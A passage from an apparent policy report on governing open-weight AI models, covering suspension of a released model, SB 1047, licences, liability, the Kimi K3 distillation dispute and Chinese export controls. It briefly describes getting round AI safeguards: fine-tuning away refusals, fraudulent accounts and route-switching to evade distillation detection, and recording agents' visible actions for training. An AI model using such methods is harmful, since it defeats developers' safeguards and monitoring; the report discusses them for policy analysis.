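| Official download page | Amazon or Hugging Face | Gone within hours |
| Ergo on Bedrock | Amazon | Stops for every customer at once |
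| Re-uploaded and altered versions on repositories | The repository | Identical copies go quickly; altered ones take longer to find |
| Ergo rented out by other hosts | Each host | Stops if the host cooperates or its contract requires it |
| Customers' own copies on rented cloud machines | The customer, or the cloud company if it knows | Many continue until someone reports them |
| Copies on private machines | Only the owner | Continue |

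If officials announced the suspension before the files came down, people would rush to download them. The smallest official version of Ergo is roughly 600 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit internet connection can download in under an hour and a half.

Searching the repository would be harder than removing one file. Amazon published Ergo at three levels of numerical precision, and every compressed or fine-tuned version has a different hash, so Hugging Face would have to rely on names, uploaders' descriptions of a model's origins, and comparisons of the weights.

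Cloud companies already have some contractual power over what customers run on rented machines. AWS's service terms require customers to follow the licence of any software they run. AWS says it can also ask a customer to remove content that it reasonably believes breaks the law or its terms. It would probably need a tip-off first, since customers expect their cloud provider not to look through their machines. Amazon is unusual because it both developed the model and owns the cloud, so an order that binds it as the developer might oblige it to act against customers' copies on AWS. An order against Nvidia over Nemotron would not reach customers' copies in this way.

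Stopping most of a model's use may not stop most of its misuse. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a model, 900 through hosts and 100 on their own machines. Ten of them misuse it, four through hosts and six privately. Stopping every hosted copy would end 90% of the use but only 40% of the misuse. Most honest private users would also stop if the government asked them to, so most of the burden would fall on honest users.

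The suspension could still be worthwhile. In this example it stops four misusers, and anyone who wanted to take their place would need expensive hardware. The smallest version of Ergo needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips and the full-precision version needs 16, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. A suspension is also a good way to replace a faulty model. Hosts can stop running the old version and resume service with the corrected one, which moves most users over within days.

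Preparation would make all this faster. Tse and colleagues cite proposals that developers write emergency plans before releasing a model. For an open model, a useful plan would list the main hosts, the largest known users and contacts at each repository. Copies on servers in other countries would remain a problem.

### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which included a shutdown duty. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before starting to train one, a developer had to be able to shut it down promptly and completely. An early draft referred to all copies and derivatives without clearly limiting the duty to those the developer held. Supporters of open models objected that nobody could promise to shut down copies on other people's computers.

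Wiener narrowed the duty in the final bill, which defined a full shutdown as stopping the training and any copies and derivatives that the developer controlled. A company that had published its weights could therefore comply by switching off its own servers.

Another clause was more threatening to open developers. It barred a company from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties. Derivatives included versions that other people had fine-tuned using up to 3 × 10^25 operations. An open developer would have had to consider, before release, how strangers might modify its model.

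SB 1047 would also have required cloud companies to verify the identity of any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines that customer used to train or run models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored whether people used them in risky settings.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, relies on published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It has no shutdown duty or ban on risky releases, so open developers can comply much more easily. But the legislature also dropped the rule for cloud providers, who could have stopped some copies of a model that its developer couldn't.

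### Licence terms as private regulation

No American law yet gives hosts or fine-tuners such duties, so the licence is often the only set of rules that comes with published weights. Amazon and Nvidia have made very different licensing choices.

Amazon's two main conditions for Ergo are its acceptable-use policy and the separate agreement for hosts above the $20 million revenue limit. ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) points out that the limit doesn't affect most businesses, because they only run the model for themselves.

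Nvidia's licence for Nemotron 3 Ultra, OpenMDW-1.1, fits on a page. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) gives the full text. Michael Dolan, who leads legal programmes at the Linux Foundation, submitted it to the Open Source Initiative for approval in August. Users may "deal in the Model Materials without restriction". If they pass the model on, they have to include the licence and any copyright notices. They lose their rights if they file a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, unless the other side sued first. The licence doesn't limit how people use the model or its outputs, so someone who used Nemotron to commit fraud would be breaking the criminal law but not the licence.

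Nvidia used to require more of those who distributed its models. Its earlier Open Model License made them comply with Nvidia's "Trustworthy AI Terms", according to NVIDIA's *License*, a page for one of its research projects. In May, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Nvidia would use OpenMDW for future releases in four model families. By August, Nvidia had applied it to 19 models.

Amazon helped develop OpenMDW, according to Hugging Face's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License*, yet it wrote a stricter licence for Ergo, probably because it has more to lose commercially than Nvidia when other companies host its model. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) treats openness as a relationship between companies, in which the leading firm can keep some control over those that build on its model. Amazon's revenue limit fits that description better than OpenMDW does.

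The limit is also the easiest part of Ergo's licence to enforce. A large host advertises its models and prices, so Amazon can see a breach on the host's website and knows whom to sue. Breaches of the acceptable-use policy are much harder to spot.

Amazon could also use the separate agreements for safety, by requiring large hosts to look for misuse, install corrected versions and stop serving Ergo on request. Nvidia has no such leverage over companies that host Nemotron under OpenMDW, so it would have to ask for their cooperation.

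Hosts can also add conditions. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash under the permissive MIT licence, but Nvidia's *GLM-5.3 Flash* page applies an Nvidia agreement to users of the copy in Nvidia's catalogue. Anyone who dislikes those terms can look for the model elsewhere, so a host's rules work only while its service is more convenient than the alternatives.

### Whether copyright protects weights

Developers of open-source software can enforce their licences because copyright protects code. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that the developer of free model-railway software could treat a company's breach of the licence conditions as copyright infringement. Developers can bring such a claim against anyone who copies the code, including people who never agreed to the licence.

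Copyright may not protect weights, because it requires a human author and an automatic procedure sets the numbers in a model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, note that there is no settled precedent but think weights are less likely than code to qualify. A developer could argue that its engineers chose the data and the design, much as an editor chooses poems for an anthology, but the engineers didn't choose any of the individual numbers.

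Without copyright, the developer has to rely mainly on contract law, and a contract binds only people who agreed to it. That probably includes someone who clicked "accept" before downloading Ergo, but not someone who got the file from a friend. Chae and colleagues add that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. The developer therefore has a stronger case if the repository makes users accept the licence before downloading, though only against those users.

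OpenMDW avoids most of this trouble because it imposes so few conditions. It covers patents, database rights and trade secrets as well as copyright, so users have permission whichever of these applies. But a company can grant only the rights it has, as Dolan explained during the review. If Nvidia had trained a model on somebody's photographs without permission, the photographer could still sue a business that used the model under OpenMDW.

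### The licences of 500 popular models

Most popular models have even fewer rules on use than Ergo. Chae and colleagues read the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. A model card is the page on which a developer describes a model's abilities and limits. Nearly all the models had one, and 85% named a licence.

Of the models, 61.4% used a permissive licence, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. Alibaba releases its Qwen models, 19.2% of the total, under permissive licences, but it also publishes a usage policy that the model cards don't mention. Alibaba would have trouble enforcing that policy because Apache 2.0 already gives users broad rights without conditions on use.

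About three quarters of the models had some safety information. This figure probably overstates the quality of the cards, because the researchers searched for keywords, and a general warning that a model may produce harmful text could count. More popular models didn't have more thorough cards, as the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how thorough the cards were. The sample included old, small models, so the survey describes common practice better than practice at the frontier.

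Chae and colleagues want developers to publish a "safety card" that lists the models a new model descends from, the models whose outputs helped train it, and the ways its safeguards fail. They would also rewrite Apache 2.0 for AI models and attach an acceptable-use policy to it. To track models downstream, they propose machine-readable records of descent, cryptographic signatures on model cards, and repository software that copies the parent model's information onto each fine-tuned version.

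These records would keep use restrictions from disappearing when someone uploads a modified version, which Tse and colleagues report happens often. They would also help a repository find a suspended model's descendants. But a person who removes a model's refusals and wants to avoid attention will leave the record blank. Researchers can sometimes identify a model's parent from its weights, or from a watermark the developer hid in them, but a skilled person can defeat both methods. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured whether better documentation reduces misuse.

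### Who pays for harm from a modified copy

If someone causes harm with a modified model, the victim can sue that person, who may be anonymous or have no money. A company like Amazon is a more attractive target. Tse and colleagues describe responsibility for modified models as unsettled, and American courts would probably start from the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. This is roughly how it might apply:

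| What happened | Who is most likely to be liable | Position of the original developer |
|---|---|---|
| An unmodified copy fails in ordinary use | The deploying business, the developer or both | Exposed if it was careless or the model was defective |
| A fault in the original survives fine-tuning | The fine-tuner, the developer or both | Still exposed, because the fault was there at release |
| A business weakens the safeguards by accident while fine-tuning | The business | Depends partly on whether it warned of the danger |
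| A criminal removes the refusals and uses the model in an attack | The criminal | Has a good defence, unless the attack was foreseeable |

Two New York cases about machines resemble the last two situations. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design because its customer had altered a safe machine. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a shop had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The same court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn users about the danger of such changes.

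By analogy, a developer could argue that it released a model with working refusals and someone else removed them. But Amazon knows before it publishes a model that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can remove its refusals, so a court might ask whether publishing the model was reasonable. A warning would do little good, since a person who removes refusals on purpose wants the dangerous answers.

Courts often don't hold a careless company liable for harm caused by someone else's deliberate crime, unless the company could have foreseen the crime. The outcome could therefore depend on the developer's own tests. If it had fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible and found little extra risk, it would have good evidence of care. If it had found that the model could help someone make a weapon and released the model anyway, the victim would have a strong case. A developer that never tested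 would leave less evidence against itself, which is an argument for making such tests compulsory.

The victim would also have to prove that the model made a difference. Investigators might never find the copy that the attacker used. Even if they did, the developer could use the marginal-risk argument as a defence in court, claiming that Kimi or another free model would have given the same help.

Disclaimers in the licence don't settle who is liable for harm. Under OpenMDW, providers are not liable for any claim arising from the model. That may stop a business that accepted the licence from suing Nvidia, but an injured third party would not have accepted it. Renting a model can give a business more protection than downloading it. Amazon covers Bedrock customers against intellectual-property claims over Ergo's output, according to ABC Money, though that would not help with an injury claim.

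European law is about to become clearer, because a 2024 directive requires EU countries to treat software, including AI, as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not carelessness. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes responsible as its manufacturer, while the original maker remains liable for defects that were already there. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects hobbyists and many universities, but Amazon could hardly argue that it publishes Ergo for non-commercial reasons. Ergo came out eight days before the cut-off, so a court may have to decide whether a later download counts as a new product on the market.

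## Foreign open models and the limits of national enforcement

A European court can order Amazon to pay damages for a defective model because Amazon has offices, customers and money in Europe. American and European authorities have far less power over Moonshot, a Beijing company that gives its models away. If the United States had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, Amazon would have lost a product, but hardly anyone would have been safer, because most people who wanted a model like it could have downloaded Moonshot's Kimi instead.

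No foreign company has published an open model as good as Claude Fable 5.2, so this objection doesn't yet apply to an open model at that level. A national rule's potential effect therefore depends partly on how far foreign open models trail the model it covers.

### The Kimi K3 dispute

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking of models for web programming, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). On 17 July, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, and American technology shares fell.

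The American government reacted before the weights were out. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were examining whether Chinese developers had built models with stolen American technology. He named sanctions and the Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist, as possible penalties. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable by training Kimi K3 on its answers, and had switched rapidly between ways of reaching Fable to avoid detection. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that he also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and using similar ones in Thailand.

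Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, so some distillation is quite plausible. But some experts doubted that Fable was Kimi K3's main source, because the two models were released so close together. Fable was also offline for all customers from 12 June to 1 July, during the export-control action against Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive also disputed the White House's account. Nvidia has an interest, though, in how the government polices its chips.

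At an assumed 5,000 tokens each, 3.4 million exchanges come to 17 billion tokens, or less than 0.1% of a training run of 30 trillion. Developers use such data late in training, when a small amount can change a model a lot, so distillation may still have helped Moonshot considerably, but it is unlikely to account for the whole model. Brookings, an American think tank, takes a similar view of Chinese labs in general and points to real innovations in their published research.

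Moonshot did not immediately respond publicly. The Chinese government had rejected earlier accusations of this kind, crediting domestic research, investment and international cooperation. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that American policymakers have turned a neutral technique into a matter of theft and national security.

Moonshot published the weights within days despite the threats. The exemption from voluntary reviews that officials described to companies on 4 August also covered Chinese open models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Sanctions were still only a possibility in October. Moonshot has since replaced Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

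### What Congress is worried about

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation. They found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, because the models are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier.

Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere built the model behind its Cursor programming tool on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren also cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, showing that 60% of the tokens in its American traffic in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

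The committees warn that such figures could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because companies that run them privately don't appear in billing records. But the 60% could also overstate it. A company that uses only Claude or GPT can buy directly from the developer, so OpenRouter's customers are probably more interested in cheap alternatives than most.

The committees compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. Models are easier to replace. A carrier has to send engineers to its masts, while many companies could switch models by changing some settings and repeating their tests. Anysphere would also need to repeat its own training on a different base model. Nobody in China can switch off or alter a downloaded model,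 though its developer could have hidden a flaw in it before release.

Uren finds the committees vague about such flaws. They warn that ordinary tests may miss problems, but that is true of tests on any model. DoorDash, another company they questioned, said it treated everything the model produced as untrusted and checked model files against their hashes. A matching hash rules out tampering, but the developer's original could still be unsafe.

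These concerns are mostly about harm to American businesses and the country's dependence on a rival. A ban on business use could greatly reduce both, because most businesses would obey it, but it would barely affect criminals who use Chinese models to attack others.

### What each tool can stop

| Tool | What it affects | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on sensitive uses | Government agencies, their contractors and critical infrastructure | Ordinary businesses and private users |
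| A general ban on business use | American companies that obey or are easy to inspect | Criminals, and users abroad |
| Rules for repositories and clouds | Downloads and rentals on American platforms | Foreign hosts and existing private copies |
| The Entity List | Exports of American technology to the developer | Downloads of the developer's models |
| Chip controls | The developer's future training and hosting | Weights already published |
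| Measures against distillation | Future copying from American models | The developer's own research |

In its annual report of 18 November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommends independent security assessments and time-limited permission for designated uses involving critical infrastructure, national security or sensitive personal data. It also wants more disclosure of where models come from, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). If Congress adopted these recommendations, a water company might need an outside assessment and a temporary permit before using Kimi to help run its pumps.

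An expiry date suits a permit for an AI model, because someone may find a serious flaw after the model has passed its assessment, or a better model may make it unnecessary to accept the risk. The permit would also need to list which changes require a new permit, because a company that fine-tuned its copy after the assessment would be running a model that nobody had assessed.

The chairmen of the two House committees want to ban Chinese models outright for some of the same uses. They would prohibit the models in federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop agencies' cybersecurity grants from paying for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian systems. These bans would be fairly easy to enforce because the government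 can inspect its own computers and cancel contracts, but they would not stop Airbnb from using Qwen for customer support.

A general ban on Chinese models would have to define which models count as Chinese. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, asks how a ban would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on local servers, to a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. Cursor's model, for example, combines Chinese weights with further American training. Buyers may not know that a model has Chinese origins. Rakuten AI 3.0, which Japan's government helped fund, was found from its configuration files to be built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The Commission's disclosure proposal would help identify such models with or without a ban.

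Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argues for a course between banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release and set testing practices for clouds that host models from untrusted developers. Three days is too short for testers to do serious hostile fine-tuning, so the assessment could only be preliminary, but it would still help a cloud company decide whether to offer the model on the first day.

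Putting a foreign developer on a trade blacklist does not stop Americans from downloading its models. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025, which restricts what Americans may export to the company. Z.ai has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and it offers models on Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Full Treasury sanctions would bar Americans from most dealings with a company, so cloud providers would probably have to drop its models. It is less clear that sanctions would prevent someone from downloading a free file, because the main American sanctions law exempts publications and other informational materials.

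Chip controls work slowly, but they affect every later model. Until recently, Chinese companies could get around them by renting Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to close that route, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some members of Congress want stricter controls in the year-end defence bill. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, argues that they have stayed close to the frontier through loopholes in these controls and through distillation. If so, closing the loopholes would widen the gap.

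American labs have also made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to spot attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk reports that early evidence from Anthropic suggests distillers are collecting 90–99% less data. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to recover hidden reasoning succeeded less than 1% of the time, down from 54%.

These measures protect a model's mathematical skill better than its programming skill. When a model solves a hard equation, the developer can hide the reasoning, which is the valuable part. But a customer who has the model repair a program needs to see which files it edits and which tests it runs. A Chinese lab can record those actions, check that the repaired program works and train on the result. It can also buy access to the model through resellers abroad, some of which sell their customers' conversations as training data.

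### Export controls on weights

Governments can also restrict the export of weights. When the Biden administration was considering export controls on closed models in 2024, an analyst quoted in Verdict's *Will US export curbs on proprietary AI models be effective?* doubted they would achieve much, because the industry seemed to be moving towards open models.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule covering chips and certain closed model weights, as FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* describes. The threshold for weights was 10^26 training operations. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one. Restricting a closed model makes little sense if people can download a better one for free, but the second exemption also meant that each more powerful open release could reduce the number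 of closed models the rule controlled.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before most companies would have had to comply, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The administration's June 2026 action against Anthropic applied to two named models that were still on Anthropic's servers.

To control open releases this way, the government would have to abandon the principle that published technology can be exported freely. A developer might challenge that as a restriction on speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, won rulings that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. Those rulings might not help Amazon much, since people write source code for others to read, which isn't true of a model's trillion weights.

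### How long an American delay would last

If an American company delays an open release, the public lacks an open model of that capability only until another developer publishes one. In December, ChinaTalk estimated that wait at six to seven months, or 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow American work closely.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, an estimate based mainly on release dates. According to ChinaTalk, the real gap may be two months longer, because American labs often keep their strongest models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

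The 13-month figure is based on a gap in computing power. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much of it as the Chinese labs. Going by how past models improved with more computing power, this gap alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. The institute also estimates that distillation lets the Chinese labs make up half of that lead. That leaves about 6.5 months, which roughly matches the lag that Epoch AI found.

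This implies that distillation is very valuable. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and if all four are worth the same amount of time, each is worth a little over three months. Recovering 6.5 months through distillation is then like having four times as much computing power.

ChinaTalk suspects that following American labs is worth somewhat more than this, because Chinese developers can also buy training data cheaply a few months later, copy proven techniques, and obtain stolen secrets. But the evidence on distillation is thin, and it includes experiments that DeepSeek ran with a much older model. The lag also varies by skill, and ChinaTalk thinks it is smallest in programming. The lag is an average for Chinese models in general. The best open ones may be further behind, because Alibaba and ByteDance have kept some of their top models closed.

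Suppose an American company had an open model ready today that matched the best closed ones. This is how much longer the world would go without such a model if the company waited:

| Length of the American delay | Chinese equivalent after 6.5 months | Chinese equivalent after 13.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 9 months | 6.5 months | 9 months |
| 18 months | 6.5 months | 13.5 months |

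A three-month review would gain the full three months in either case. An 18-month ban would mostly give the market to a Chinese developer unless something else slowed that developer down. Delaying open releases would not by itself move China from the middle column to the right-hand one, because Chinese labs could still learn from Claude and GPT through their hosted services.

Publishing the model would help Chinese labs more than distillation does, because they would get the weights and could build on them at once. For a model like Ergo, which is no better overall than Kimi, both the delay and the release matter much less.

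### Whom a ban would stop

The objection that only law-abiding people would obey a ban is largely right about foreign governments and well-funded criminals. An intelligence service, or a gang that can afford the hardware, can download Kimi wherever it likes and run it on its own computers. Kimi K3 takes a little over three hours to download on a 1-gigabit connection, so it would circulate on file-sharing networks even if every American site removed it.

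The objection is weaker for people with little money or skill, who mostly depend on someone else to host the model and remove its refusals. If Hugging Face and the American clouds dropped Kimi, some of these people would give up trying to use it. This is the strongest part of MacCarthy's reply that a ban can work through the big platforms.

A ban would also greatly reduce accidents, because honest companies cause them and would comply with the ban. An agent that deletes a customer's records does the same damage whether or not anyone intended it.

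A ban would probably do less to prevent hacking than to prevent biological weapons attacks. Organised gangs and governments carry out many of the worst cyberattacks, and they can run their own copies. Worries about biological weapons often involve one person or a small group with little money, who might be put off by losing easy access. But one determined person who found a copy of the model could still do enormous harm, so even a large reduction in use would leave a serious risk.

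Removing the models from American platforms would also harm security. Police with a warrant can get whatever records an American host keeps, while a host in another country may ignore the warrant. Defenders would also lose tools. Just Security and the Atlantic Council both cite Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. Lawmakers could exempt approved security teams, but small organisations might not get approval in time.

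Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor's view that a country can't stop software at its border and should strengthen its defences instead. This is better advice for hacking than for biological threats, where defences are slower.

### China's own rules

China regulates chatbots much more strictly than published weights. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to block content the government forbids. Those whose services could influence public opinion also have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules cover services for people in China, so they don't apply to a copy of Kimi running in the United States.

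The Chinese government could have limited open releases under its existing powers. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* takes the absence of limits as a sign that officials didn't think the risk was serious enough to justify them. But it also discusses a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to talk about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models.

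On 16 October, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Developers would need a licence to export the weights of models above certain thresholds, along with private technology such as source code. According to ChinaTalk, a model would be covered if it met any one of these tests:

- it took at least 10^26 operations to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or usage.

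The Straits Times describes a narrower draft, which would cover a model only if it was also trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. If that reading is right, a developer might avoid the controls by not training on such data.

No Chinese model was known to have reached 10^26 operations by 20 October, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25. But Chinese labs are short of computing power, so they often build very large sparse models. Kimi K3 and three others had at least 2 trillion weights. The Chinese test of size would therefore cover Kimi K3, while American laws that count only operations probably miss it. A lab could avoid the size test by stopping at 1.9 trillion weights, though it might still be caught by the rankings.

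China's draft export controls don't ban open releases. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development, which would let developers export once they have registered (Global Times, *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreign customers could also keep using hosted Chinese models through websites and apps.

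Even so, the proposal would give the government more control. Officials could learn of a release before it happened, and they could withhold an automatic licence much more easily than they could take away a right to publish. The consultation ended on 15 November. A registration requirement took effect when the ministry announced the draft and lasts until the revised list comes into force. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before the new list applies.

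Chinese policy on open models is mixed. Xi has encouraged open source without attaching conditions, while the planning ministry has tied it to compliance systems and the standards body has begun drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models. China also gains influence when other countries build on its models, which gives it a reason not to restrict them too much. If it did restrict the strongest ones, an American release could be delayed for longer before a foreign equivalent appeared.

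### Prospects for shared testing

Either government can test a model without the other's permission once its weights are public. Cooperation would matter most before publication, when a bad test result could still stop the release.

They have some reason to cooperate. The Commerce Ministry justified its draft partly by the danger that non-state groups could use AI to write malicious code and attack critical systems. American officials worry about the same thing. A terrorist group with a dangerous biological model would threaten both countries, no matter which one the model came from.

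It is harder to say who would run the tests. China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that June that the association was a network of existing institutions that mainly represented China abroad and did not seem designed to test frontier models. In the United States, CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and the government's main hacking test is classified.

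Shared hacking tests would be especially difficult, because each side would have to reveal techniques it might want to use or defend against. After the Kimi K3 dispute, American labs would also be reluctant to give a Chinese institution access to an unreleased model.

A narrower agreement on biology seems more realistic. Each government could test its own developers' models before release, using agreed methods, and share only whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai shows that at least some Chinese developers are willing to set such thresholds and consider withholding weights. Open models would also make cheating riskier. If China cleared a dangerous model and Moonshot published it, American testers could download the weights and repeat the test. This would be too late to stop that release, but it would help them judge whether to trust China's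 next result.

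## What the rules would do to competition and to release decisions

Testing a model thoroughly for dangerous biology costs about the same for Nvidia as for a start-up. If the test costs $20 million, Nvidia could cover it with about 40 minutes of profit, based on its latest quarter. A start-up that expects to make $30 million from its model would spend two thirds of that money on the test. Rules about testing and release therefore affect which companies can compete, and some would change what a company decides to publish.

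### Who bears the cost

| Rule | Closed labs | Rich open-weight developers | Small open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed testing costs | Minor | Minor | Heavy, unless the law exempts them |
| A delay before release | Expensive for whoever leads | Cheaper while they are behind | Cheap in sales, but hard on a company short of cash |
| An exemption for open models | Competitors skip a review that they must pass | They gain by publishing | They gain, and get more models to build on |
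| A bar on dangerous open models | They gain customers | They can host the model if they own a cloud | They lose the strongest models to build on |

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) accepts the security case for testing but notes that a well-funded lab can absorb the cost more easily than a small open-source team. Thresholds for computing power or revenue solve much of this problem, but they don't protect small developers from indirect effects. Most small developers fine-tune models that somebody else trained, so a start-up with no legal duties would still suffer if Nvidia stopped publishing its models because of a rule.

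A delay hurts a leader most because customers pay extra for the best model only while it is the best. If a lab is three months ahead and has to wait a month for a review, while the company behind it falls under the threshold and doesn't wait, the leader loses a third of its time with the best model. A follower that had to wait would lose a month of sales at ordinary prices. But some followers train their models on the leader's answers, so delaying the leader's release slows them down too.

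A bar on dangerous open models helps companies that sell hosted access, since customers who wanted the weights have to rent something instead.

### A model of rules that reward openness

Some rules, such as the European exemption, place fewer requirements on developers that publish their models. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies such rules as a game between two companies. The generalist has trained a general-purpose model, and the specialist adapts it to a particular job, such as reviewing contracts.

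A regulator moves first and announces two numbers. The openness threshold, θ, is how open a model must be to qualify as open, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty, p, is what it costs a developer to fall short, for instance the paperwork that open developers avoid. The companies then take three steps:

1. They agree on how to split the revenue from closed access. The generalist's share is δ.
2. The generalist chooses how open to make the model, ω. A value near 0 means a closed model, and 1 means that everything is public, with no limits on use.
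3. The specialist decides how much to improve the model, from its initial performance α₀ to a final performance α₁.

The revenue is equal to the final performance, and the two companies' payoffs are:

generalist = [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

specialist = [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

The generalist pays p only if ω is below θ. The constant ε is the indirect reward from openness, such as a better reputation. The constant c is the cost of running the model, and this cost shifts from the generalist to the specialist as the model becomes more open. The term α₀ω is the cost of preparing a model for open release, including managing its risks. The squared term makes each further improvement cost the specialist more, and dividing it by ω makes improvement cheaper on a more open model.

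Both companies look ahead, so the way to solve the game is to start from the last step. The specialist does best by choosing

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2

Qiu and colleagues work through a case with a weak model, where α₀ = 0.1, c = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. The regulator sets a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05:

| | No rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Openness, ω | about 0 | 0.6 |
| Generalist's share, δ | 0.53 | 0.97 |
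| Final performance, α₁ | 0.102 | 0.275 |
| Generalist's payoff | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Specialist's payoff | 0.048 | 0.109 |

With the rule, the final performance is 0.1 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.388 − 0.03)/2 = 0.275. The generalist keeps 44.8% of that, or 0.123. It then pays 0.060 to prepare the release and 0.005 to run its part of the service, which leaves 0.058.

Both companies gain from the rule, and they need it because they agree on the split before the generalist chooses how open to be. With a share of 0.97 and no penalty, the generalist would earn 0.092 by breaking its word and keeping the model closed. The specialist knows this and wouldn't agree to that share. The penalty cuts that payoff to 0.042, which is less than the 0.058 the generalist would earn by opening the model, so the specialist can trust it to do so.

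The result is very different for a strong model. If α₀ is 1 and everything else stays the same, the generalist loses money at an openness of 0.6 however the companies split the revenue. At a share of 0.97, it would earn 0.92 from a closed model, so it would stay closed and pay any penalty below 0.92. A higher penalty would drive it out of the market. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 works better, because the generalist would then earn about 0.40 by complying, and a penalty a little above 0.5 would make it comply.

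The study's main finding is that a rule's effect depends on how good the model already is. Openness rules can benefit both companies when the model is weak, but when it is strong they can at best move money from the generalist to the specialist. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, which leaves both companies poorer.

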